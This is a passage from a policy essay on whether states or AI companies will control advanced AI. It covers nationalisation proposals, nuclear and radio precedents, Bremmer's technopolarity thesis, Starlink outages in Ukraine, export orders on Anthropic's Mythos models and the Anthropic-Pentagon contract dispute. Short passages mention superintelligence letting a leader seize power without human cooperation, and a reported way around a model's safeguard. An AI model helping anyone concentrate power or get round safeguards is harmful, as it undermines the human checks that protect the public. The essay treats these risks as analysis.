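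Ding and Dafoe's main case is electricity. Armies and navies used it for communications, lighting and the control of guns, and without it there would have been no radio or radar. Its military effect came from many uses rather than a single weapon. Much of the effect was also indirect, since factories with electric motors could produce more weapons and ammunition. Someone in the 1880s who judged electricity by the military devices then available would have foreseen little of this, and they warn against judging AI in that way.

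Horowitz expects commercial technology to spread quickly and first-mover advantages to shrink, while Ding and Dafoe expect slow effects and a lasting advantage for countries with the right industries. Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the spread of a technology from the spread of ways to use it. Engineers in many countries had dynamos within a few years of one another, but it took decades to rebuild factories around electric motors. A country can have the same models as its rivals and still spend a generation behind them in using those models. Adoption therefore matters more in both theories, but fast diffusion between countries will level the balance of power less than Horowitz's first scenario implies.

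Ding and Dafoe's fourth feature matters most for control. A strong civilian industry helps an armed force only if its companies will supply that force on terms it can accept. In the electrical age governments could usually count on this, especially in wartime. The theory is otherwise about states, but it depends heavily on this assumption about companies.

### From states to firms

Put together, the diffusion argument runs as follows:

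1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and firms develop most of it for commercial reasons.
2. The AI that matters to armed forces is close enough to commercial AI for them to adapt one from the other.
3. Technology with a commercial market spreads between countries faster than purely military technology does.
4. The faster a technology spreads, the sooner its first holder loses the edge.
5. When rivals hold similar technology, the differences between them come from how well their organisations and workforces use it.
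6. Among states, therefore, lasting advantage goes to good adopters more than to first inventors.

The data on who makes notable models support the opening premise well. The historical cases support the premise that advantage goes to those who use a technology best, although Horowitz and Ding each chose cases that suited a theory. The claim that armed forces can adapt commercial AI is much less certain, and Horowitz himself doubts it for some important uses. Fast diffusion would no longer imply a short lead if AI sped up its own development enough.

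Even if every premise is true, the conclusion only compares countries with each other, such as the United States with China or France with Brazil, and not with firms such as OpenAI. It would take several more premises to show that governments have little to fear from private control of AI because the technology will reach them anyway.

One condition is that governments have a choice of suppliers, so that no company can cut them off by refusing to sell. Fast diffusion makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, because a technology can spread to a hundred countries and still come from three firms. Another is that the alternatives are good enough. A model that is some months behind may process forms well but do badly at defending a network against someone with a newer one. A government also needs to keep what it adopts. Railways stayed in the country that built them, but the owner of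 a model offered through an API can withdraw it or change the terms. Finally, government bodies have to be able to absorb the technology, which Horowitz says large, established organisations find hard.

The opposite conclusion, that firms will gain power at the expense of states, requires different premises. Horowitz's framework can include actors other than states, as the terrorism case shows, and AI companies look better than any defence ministry by his signs of organisational capital. They are young, they spend a very large share of their money on research, and their staff define their task broadly. They also get each new model before their customers do. So the theory gives a reason to expect AI companies to be among the best users of AI. But Horowitz's armed groups and navies were trying to beat opponents of the same kind, and a company can become very productive without beating a state.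 One would also have to show that its gains give it something a government needs and cannot take by law, tax or force.

Fast diffusion also affects the four powers over AI differently. It gives more governments and firms access to AI, and it weakens any single supplier's power to set terms, because customers can go elsewhere. For the same reason, it weakens everyone's power to deny AI to others or to stop it. For example, an open-weight model that lets a ministry stop depending on one American company is also available to the ministry's enemies.

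## The view that the state will take over

A government can leave AI to private firms if it expects that its rivals will have similar systems and that nobody will gain much by being first. But if it expects the first owner of a very powerful system to win wars, it has a strong reason to take control of that system. Several writers predict nationalisation, which means state ownership or direct command of AI developers, and others recommend it. A person can hold either view without the other.

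Two executives discussed government control of AI in March 2026, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also snubbed the military. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to recommending government development when he said that AGI might be better as a government project, but he added that this did not seem very likely on the current course. The technology news site Futurism reported both remarks.

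### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known prediction in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI will soon lead to superintelligence (systems much smarter than people), which will be a decisive military technology. A lead of months could settle a conflict.
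2. Officials will recognise this once AI automates a lot of office work or does something frightening, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
3. A company cannot protect such a system from a determined foreign intelligence service. That takes strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres.
4. A democracy will not leave a weapon of this power under the command of a chief executive.
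5. Regulation is too slow for a period in which the situation changes every week, and competing companies will struggle to agree among themselves to slow down.
6. Only a government can organise an alliance of democracies and stop hostile states from building superintelligence of their own.

The takeover he describes would not require the state to own the labs. He thinks its relationship with them could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the leading labs merging more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture. Congress would pay for the computers, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would develop civilian uses on their own, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

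Aschenbrenner argues that officials will eventually act, and points to early 2020, when American leaders played down Covid for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research. For months the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only in December 1941, the month the United States entered the war. But the government did act in both cases. In the 1990s, however, American officials who saw strong encryption as a threat to national security restricted its export and proposed a chip that would let investigators read messages, then largely gave up as commercial encryption spread.

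His point about security is harder to answer, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets a working system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But a government can vet a company's staff and guard its buildings without taking command of it, as it does with defence contractors. Government command doesn't guarantee security either, since the original, army-run Manhattan Project lost important bomb designs to Soviet spies.

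Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", yet most steps in his argument are about what the country needs. They support a prediction only if the people in power see the same needs and can act on them. He admits he is not confident a government project would be competent.

Events in 2026 fit his prediction of growing alarm better than his prediction of a state takeover. Rai reports in *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake as Trump weighs public share* that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, then lifted the order. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But Donald Trump told TIME in September that he would not nationalise the frontier labs (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He predicted the takeover for 2027 or 2028,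 so it could still happen on time, but so far the labs have not merged and still answer to their own boards.

### Arguments for public ownership

In May 2026 two economists, Taimur Baig of the Singaporean bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, recommended nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, sets out their reasons before rejecting most of their conclusion. Advanced AI could help someone disrupt a power grid or design a lethal pathogen, and states already control nuclear technology, which is also dual-use. A handful of firms are building systems that whole economies may run on, and they could turn that position into political power. The public also funded decades of the research and produced the data used to train the models, so it has a claim to part of the profits. Answering their critics on DBS's podcast *Kopi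 Time E178*, the two also cite AI's strategic importance.

These reasons call for different remedies. To guard against a pathogen, the state needs the power to stop a model or deny it to certain people, which a dividend would not provide. To share the profits, the state needs only a tax or a block of shares, and officials would not have to run a laboratory. The worry about political power comes closest to supporting public ownership of the labs, but ownership would give that power to whoever runs the government.

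In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the government should turn the two companies into public agencies if investors decide that they cannot earn a growing return. The agencies would provide AI as a public good and pay salaries in line with the civil service. Because this takeover would follow commercial failure, the companies would be much cheaper to buy than in the takeover Aschenbrenner expects, which is prompted by their technical success.

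### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner, Baig and Annett all use nuclear technology as a model. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made it a state monopoly in the United States and created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants. The commission owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for nuclear weapons. Information about weapons and fissile material was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person was a private scientist who had never worked for the government. A single agency could therefore build the technology, set the terms of its use, deny it to others and stop it.

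The monopoly still relied on companies. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, both under contract and with government-owned equipment.

In 1954 Congress passed a second Atomic Energy Act, which let private firms build, own and run reactors under a licence from the commission. Firms could also patent civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons and owned reactor fuel until 1964. Through licensing, it could still set terms, refuse an applicant or shut a plant down.

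The monopoly of 1946 was workable partly because its key material was scarce. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and separating it took enormous plants. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which almost always comes from one Taiwanese company. A government can count chips and restrict their sale, so AI partly meets this condition. But chips have thousands of legitimate buyers, and a thief can make endless copies of a stolen model, which is impossible with stolen bomb material.

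The state had also built the plants itself, so in 1946 it had no owners to buy out. Today, companies own most of the world's AI computing power. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard points out that frontier labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, gas turbines and grid connections. That makes them easier to seize than a group of researchers with laptops, but a seizure would be expensive and legally difficult. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly $35 billion in today's money. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

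Of the three conditions, secrecy is the one AI meets least. American physicists began holding back papers on fission in 1940, before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. AI companies became secretive only after the basic techniques were in textbooks. A government could still classify the newest methods and the weights of unreleased models. But even with all three conditions in place, the US government's monopoly held only within the United States, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act.

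Radio is a better precedent for a state taking over a technology that companies already sell. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the navy took over private radio stations or closed them. It wanted to keep control permanently, but Congress did not agree, and the stations returned to private hands after the war. The navy then encouraged General Electric to set up an American radio company, RCA, so that a British-controlled firm would not dominate the business. Aschenbrenner could take some support from this, since the state stepped in when it thought security required it, but the takeover required a war and ended soon after it.

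### Soft nationalisation

The US government could get much of what Aschenbrenner thinks it needs without owning or merging any labs. It may care a great deal about weapons, hacking and what reaches China, but very little about how a company runs its chatbot. Under "soft" nationalisation, it would gradually build up control through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and vetoes. Officials could put permanent inspectors in the labs, as they do at nuclear power plants, or require approval for large training runs. They could even choose directors and executives, as they did in 2008 at the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Each step responds to a particular worry, so there may be no single day when the government clearly takes over.

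Full nationalisation looks less likely than these smaller measures. Google's AI laboratory is part of a much larger business, and separating the two would harm both. Officials may also fear that merging competing labs would end the country's lead. The government would therefore take ownership only if the smaller measures failed.

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation in this sense has already begun, and not only in the United States. India gives AI companies public computing power and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. Gulf states build AI with their sovereign wealth funds, and the European Union is raising capital for "AI factories". But Kalash's definition also covers subsidies and export controls. By that standard, many governments nationalised farming and aircraft manufacture long ago, and the prediction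 that they will nationalise AI is almost certain to come true. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" "can obscure as much as it clarifies".

It is clearer to look at which powers a government gets from each measure.

| Measure | Example | What the government gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's defence work | Terms for its own use |
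| Security clearance | Vetting of staff for secret work | A say in who may build, and power to deny secrets to outsiders |
| Export or release order | The 2026 order to Anthropic on foreign users | Power to deny |
| "Golden share" | US Steel, 2025 | A veto over some company decisions |
| Passive shares | Intel, 2025 | Money, and none of the four powers |

The state could effectively take over AI firms through a combination of clearances, orders and vetoes. Most of the attention has gone to passive shares, which could not give the state that control.

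### The stake in Intel and the talks with OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to convert $8.9 billion of granted but unpaid funding for Intel into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*. The holding is passive and carries no board seat. Its value rose to as much as $61 billion but had fallen to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

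Trump had considerable influence over Intel before the government owned any of it. He called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and days later announced the deal for a government stake, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think-tank, says in the same article that the administration acquired its stakes without approval from Congress. The golden share in US Steel gives the government more control than its much more valuable holding in Intel.

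The OpenAI stake is still a proposal. Altman first raised the idea with the administration in 2025, according to a CNBC source cited in Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported "early conversations" about giving the government 5% of the company. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, values such a stake at about $42.6 billion. Under the proposal, other leading AI firms would also contribute 5% to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays dividends. The plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. Anthropic was exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector, and both it and the administration denied discussing a stake.

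When TIME asked Trump why the government did not take shares in the AI labs, as it had in Intel, he said, "I might." CBS News's account of the government's holdings, from about the start of December 2026, lists Intel and several mining companies but not OpenAI, so the talks do not seem to have produced a deal. Trump has also said that it is probably not too late to take a stake in Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* found no sign of negotiations with the company.

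A stake of this kind could leave the government with less control in practice. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may hesitate to investigate it or to enforce liability rules against it. Schneier and Sanders similarly argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) that companies would give up shares because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares in return. Kalash proposes a separate fund with little or no voting power and no say over what the models produce. That would reduce the conflict of interest but also make the stake useless as a means of control.

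Private companies are providing most of the money for at least one government project. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, and the government was expected to add $100 million, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). By contrast, the government funded the Manhattan Project and hired companies to do the work. A government that depends on companies for both money and work is in a weaker position to give them orders.

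### Has AI already spread too far?

Khanna objects to the nuclear comparison because a state can fence off a reactor and guard its uranium, but AI is code and know-how that researchers in many countries already have. Chinese developers have also released open-weight models, and nationalising OpenAI would not take those out of circulation.

Aschenbrenner replies that the government needs to control only the systems that matter most. He expects training clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. Khanna partly agrees, since he thinks the nuclear analogy holds to some extent for frontier models but much less for chips or applications. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the lead over open models is long enough to matter, and only for a government with frontier labs on its territory. Singapore,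 which mostly uses models from elsewhere, could nationalise its whole AI industry and still not control a frontier model.

### Would a government build more slowly?

Adam Thierer, who opposes both hard and soft nationalisation, argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition shows an industry which ideas work. Under public ownership, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Khanna is more explicit about speed, and expects AI from state-owned labs to arrive later and be less capable, though possibly safer.

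The Manhattan Project shows that a state project can be fast. It produced a bomb less than four years after the full effort began, with private contractors doing much of the work, and Aschenbrenner wants a similar arrangement for AI. But a state-run frontier AI project would have to compete with a commercial market, which the Manhattan Project did not. The Pentagon's chip programme faced such competition in the 1980s and was slow and costly. Researchers on civil-service pay could also leave for any private lab that remained.

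Some people who favour public ownership for safety reasons might accept slower progress, but Aschenbrenner cannot, because his project has to stay ahead of China. The risk of slower progress makes a state takeover less likely only if officials believe in that risk, because a frightened government may take over an industry that it is bad at running.

### Would a single project concentrate too much power?

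Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its researchers found the effects on security and competition hard to predict. A single project would end the race between Western companies but might provoke China to race harder. It would give spies fewer places to attack but a more valuable target. The researchers were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because it would remove the rivals that limit each company and bring the surviving project much closer to the government. They tentatively concluded, mainly for this reason, that a merger would be harmful, but stressed how uncertain the overall question was.

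Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse than state control. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he notes that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. The American state already has the weapons to seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have so far stopped it from doing so. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials, because Congress as a whole knew nothing about the Manhattan Project.

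His argument is weakest on the officers. They can block an illegal order because a president needs people to carry it out, but superintelligence could do much of their work. Aschenbrenner says the same of companies, where a rogue chief executive would not need the staff's cooperation once AI had replaced most of them. Courts and elections would still exist, but they too depend on people to enforce their decisions.

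Having several competing labs would offer some protection, because a president who wanted to misuse AI would need more than one company to cooperate. Soft nationalisation could gradually remove that protection without merging the labs. If the government vets every lab's staff and can secretly order any lab to change or withhold a model, the companies may still compete for customers while all taking instructions from the same office.

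## The view that firms have become powers in their own right

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Technopolar Moment* that a few technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. He extended the argument to AI in 2023 and changed it substantially in 2025. He is less sure that governments are in charge than people who predict nationalisation, who assume that AI companies will obey once a government is alarmed enough to give orders.

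### Sovereignty over digital space

Sovereignty normally means supreme authority over a territory, including the right to make its laws and the force to uphold them. Bremmer claims less for companies. Quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he says they have "a form of sovereignty" over digital space but face constraints on their power to act. According to Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), influence in the new order comes from control over data, algorithms and servers, and no longer from territory and military might.

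Companies make and enforce rules in that space. Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* cites as evidence the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Acting of their own accord, Facebook and Twitter removed Donald Trump, who was still president, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Parler went offline for weeks because it ran on Amazon's servers, so a company that rents out computers can also decide which other companies get to operate.

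Bremmer says that technology firms now supply security as well. He credits Microsoft with being the first to discover and cut off the Russian hackers who had broken into American government agencies in 2020. In fact, the security company FireEye raised the alarm, but this supports his argument equally well, because FireEye was also a private firm and the National Security Agency had missed the intrusion.

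He thinks only some of these companies want to compete with states. "Globalist" firms want governments to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere, while "nationalist" firms ultimately serve their home country's interests. Only the "techno-utopians", led by charismatic founders, hope to take over the work of states. A nationalist company could therefore be very powerful without reducing its own government's control.

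### AI and the 2025 revision

In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) applied the argument to AI. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of specialist companies control what AI models can do, who has access to them, and how and where people can use them. They expected AI to develop outside government whether these firms kept that control or lost it to many smaller developers. For at least the next few years, they thought a few businesses would largely determine its course, regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

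In "The AI Power Paradox", Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman concluded that AI companies should attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements, because governments "neither understand nor control AI". Suleyman had an interest in this proposal, since he ran the AI developer Inflection AI at the time. The two also wanted states to keep a final veto, which only makes sense if states can stop a company. Their complaint was therefore that governments act too slowly and know too little about AI. The European Union did regulate online platforms, but it took a decade or more.

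*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) describes a world split between two models. In China, technology firms answer to the Communist Party, which reasserted its authority after a crackdown on Alibaba's Jack Ma in 2020. In the United States, a few firms and their owners increasingly shape government policy. Bremmer argues in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that they have a practical reason to do so, because AI and other frontier technologies can't scale without state support. His main example of this influence is Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024 and then led an office that cut tens of thousands of federal jobs.

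This revision weakens the original claim. In 2021, companies were powerful because they ruled a space that governments could barely reach. By 2025, they were powerful because they had influence over a government, which is valuable only if the government itself has power. Such influence can also end quickly. Bremmer warned in May 2025 that the alliance might fray. By July, according to Reuters (2025), Musk had left his role and was feuding with Trump, who threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

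### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help on Twitter, and ten hours later Musk replied that the service was active. Documents that Reuters reviewed show that SpaceX was already discussing Starlink for Ukraine with the US government before the war, which suggests that the decision was not Musk's alone. Other governments then paid for much of the service. Poland bought about half of the roughly 50,000 terminals that Ukraine had received by April 2025, and covers their subscriptions.

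Bremmer's best-known example is Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that in 2022 Musk secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that Musk had refused a request to extend it there (Snopes, 2023). In a second correction, Isaacson said he had wrongly thought that Musk first decided the policy that night (Fortune, 2023).

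Musk refused, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Whether he was free to agree is disputed. He later said that American sanctions barred the service in Crimea without government approval, but the US Treasury had not confirmed this when Snopes published its article. He also said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on, and that none came. Bremmer writes that even pleas from the Pentagon failed to convince Musk. Both accounts could be true, because those pleas were not a presidential order. But Bremmer does not mention the sanctions, and if Musk was right about them, SpaceX was partly following American law.

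The Kherson case is better evidence for Bremmer's view, although it became public two months after his 2025 essay. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas that included Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones monitoring Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

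SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. The reporters could not establish his motive, the exact date or the full extent of the outage. One witness said it lasted several hours, and another said several days. Musk had been talking to senior American officials in the preceding weeks, and some of them shared his fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The report contains no evidence that they asked him to cut the service.

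The Pentagon later confirmed, in June 2023, that it was paying for Starlink in Ukraine, but it kept the cost and length of the contract secret, according to Defense News (2023). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) reported that two contracts covered 3,000 terminals on Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink. That was about 6% of the terminals Ukraine had received by the following April. Without the contract terms, we can't tell whether SpaceX could still switch those terminals off.

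Ukraine could not easily switch suppliers either. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, its most advanced competitor, had about 650. After the Kherson outage, Ukrainian officials worked to charm Musk, and the minister who had first asked for his help publicly expressed trust in the service.

### Restricted release of cyber models

In 2026, AI developers made similar choices about whom to serve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit software flaws, which makes it useful to both network defenders and attackers. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it gave access to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure and planned no public release.

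Anthropic soon proposed adding about 70 more. White House officials opposed this on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of Mythos.

On 12 June the government went beyond objecting and issued an export-control order covering two newer versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was meant for the public and had more safeguards. Anthropic disabled both for all users, probably because it could not quickly separate foreign nationals from other users. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Reuters'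 *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100. Many of them already belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own group of early users. By 1 July the White House had cleared both models after a cyber review, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026).

OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement without a public order. In June it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the partners' details to the authorities. Sam Altman accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how officials had chosen the companies allowed to use Mythos.

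| Power | Starlink in Ukraine | Restricted AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To build | SpaceX, with no close competitor | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| To set terms of use | SpaceX, and perhaps the Pentagon for the service it buys | The companies, under government review in the case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| To deny | SpaceX, and the US government if sanctions applied in Crimea | The companies at first, then the US government as well |
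| To stop | SpaceX, which reportedly used it around Kherson | Anthropic, which used it in June because of a government order |

Bremmer and Suleyman's essay proved wrong about the American government within three years, at least on who may use a model. It was closer to the truth about other governments. Ukraine had no legal authority over SpaceX, and a German bank that wanted Mythos 5 in late June 2026 needed the consent of both an American company and the American government.

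### What companies need from states

Bremmer himself provides much of the case against corporate sovereignty. Corporations exist only because states have laws that create them, and their servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory. *The Rise of Web3*, by Khanna and Srinivasan, reports that the political scientist Stephen Walt answered Bremmer by arguing that nation-states will remain dominant. Khanna and Srinivasan think that technology is changing the nature of both states and companies.

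Even the most powerful firms depend on states. SpaceX needs a US licence for each launch and permission to use radio frequencies in every country where it sells Starlink. An AI developer needs building permits and a power supply for its data centres, and the huge sums it spends on those sites make it harder for the developer to leave a country whose government becomes hostile. The developer also needs courts to enforce contracts and protect trade secrets, chips, which governments can block with export controls, and visas for foreign researchers. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

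The June order allowed the government to restrict some of Anthropic's staff from working with the company's own model for two weeks. Employees who were not US citizens needed an export licence for Mythos 5 until the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly lifted the order and wrote that the requirement would no longer apply to them.

States also depend on firms. The US government has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, and cancelling them would hurt Musk. But when Musk, during his feud with Trump, threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, NASA's lawyers felt they had to examine whether this amounted to notice of termination. He later withdrew the threat.

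Bremmer argues that earlier corporate giants such as the East India Company were different because they operated in physical space and through governments. I think this comparison hurts his case more than it helps. The East India Company collected taxes and commanded an army of more than 200,000 men, so it came much closer to sovereignty than Facebook or OpenAI. Even so, the British government took over its Indian territories in 1858.

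Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, two political scientists, argue that private networks can make states stronger. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they observe that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, usually because companies find this efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off its enemies. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

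A model that runs only on its developer's computers is a hub of this kind. Washington could deny Mythos 5 to people all over the world by ordering one company to change who could use it, without building anything itself. The more customers Anthropic has, the more people such an order affects. An open-weight model has no hub, so this method does not work on it.

This power is not exclusively American. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell summarises a later article in which he and Newman argue that the United States must adapt to a world where others have chokepoints too. China, for instance, has used its dominance in rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. This limits American power, but it gives power to another state, not to a company.

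### When governments know too little or act too late

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs both legal authority over a hub and institutions capable of using it. This gives Bremmer's side its best answer, because a government may have all the legal authority it needs and still fail to affect what happens.

During the Kherson outage, Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, whose staff could offer few explanations. The US government had plenty of leverage over SpaceX through launch licences and contracts. But threatening to revoke a licence or getting a court order takes time, and the outage ended within days. The Pentagon did not confirm its own Starlink contract for Ukraine until eight months later.

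The June order shows that a government can sometimes act quickly, so the argument about speed applies better to legislation than to executive orders. But the order was blunt, because American organisations also lost access to the models even though officials were worried about foreign misuse. The government also relied on Anthropic's help to find a solution. Anthropic said it understood that officials knew of a way around a safeguard in Fable 5, and Lutnick credited the company's work with the government when he relaxed the order.

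Some agencies were struggling to use the technology that the White House was restricting. Two days before the order, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks.

A government can fix some of this ignorance by hiring experts and testing models before release, as Britain does through its state-run AI Security Institute. Advance notice is harder to secure. American officials had been discussing Mythos with Anthropic since April, so they had weeks to decide what they would not allow. At Kherson, as far as anyone has established, there was no warning before the signal was lost.

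## Whether a firm can refuse a state: the United States and China

Anthropic told the Pentagon months in advance that it would refuse two uses of its Claude models. It exchanged draft terms with officials from December 2025 to March 2026 and offered to help the military change suppliers if the two sides could not agree. The Trump administration then tried to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every defence contractor. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits have made many of the emails and memos public. China has no comparable record, because its AI companies do not publish their dealings with the army and rarely take the state to court.

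### A contract with two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the military has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies won contracts with the same ceiling that month.

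Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the public version. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute over these limits. She found that the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security problem before 2026, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

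The customer had only promised to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Once Anthropic had delivered a model for use on military systems, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It could set terms for the model's use but could not stop that use, whereas SpaceX could do both with its service in Ukraine.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

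### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

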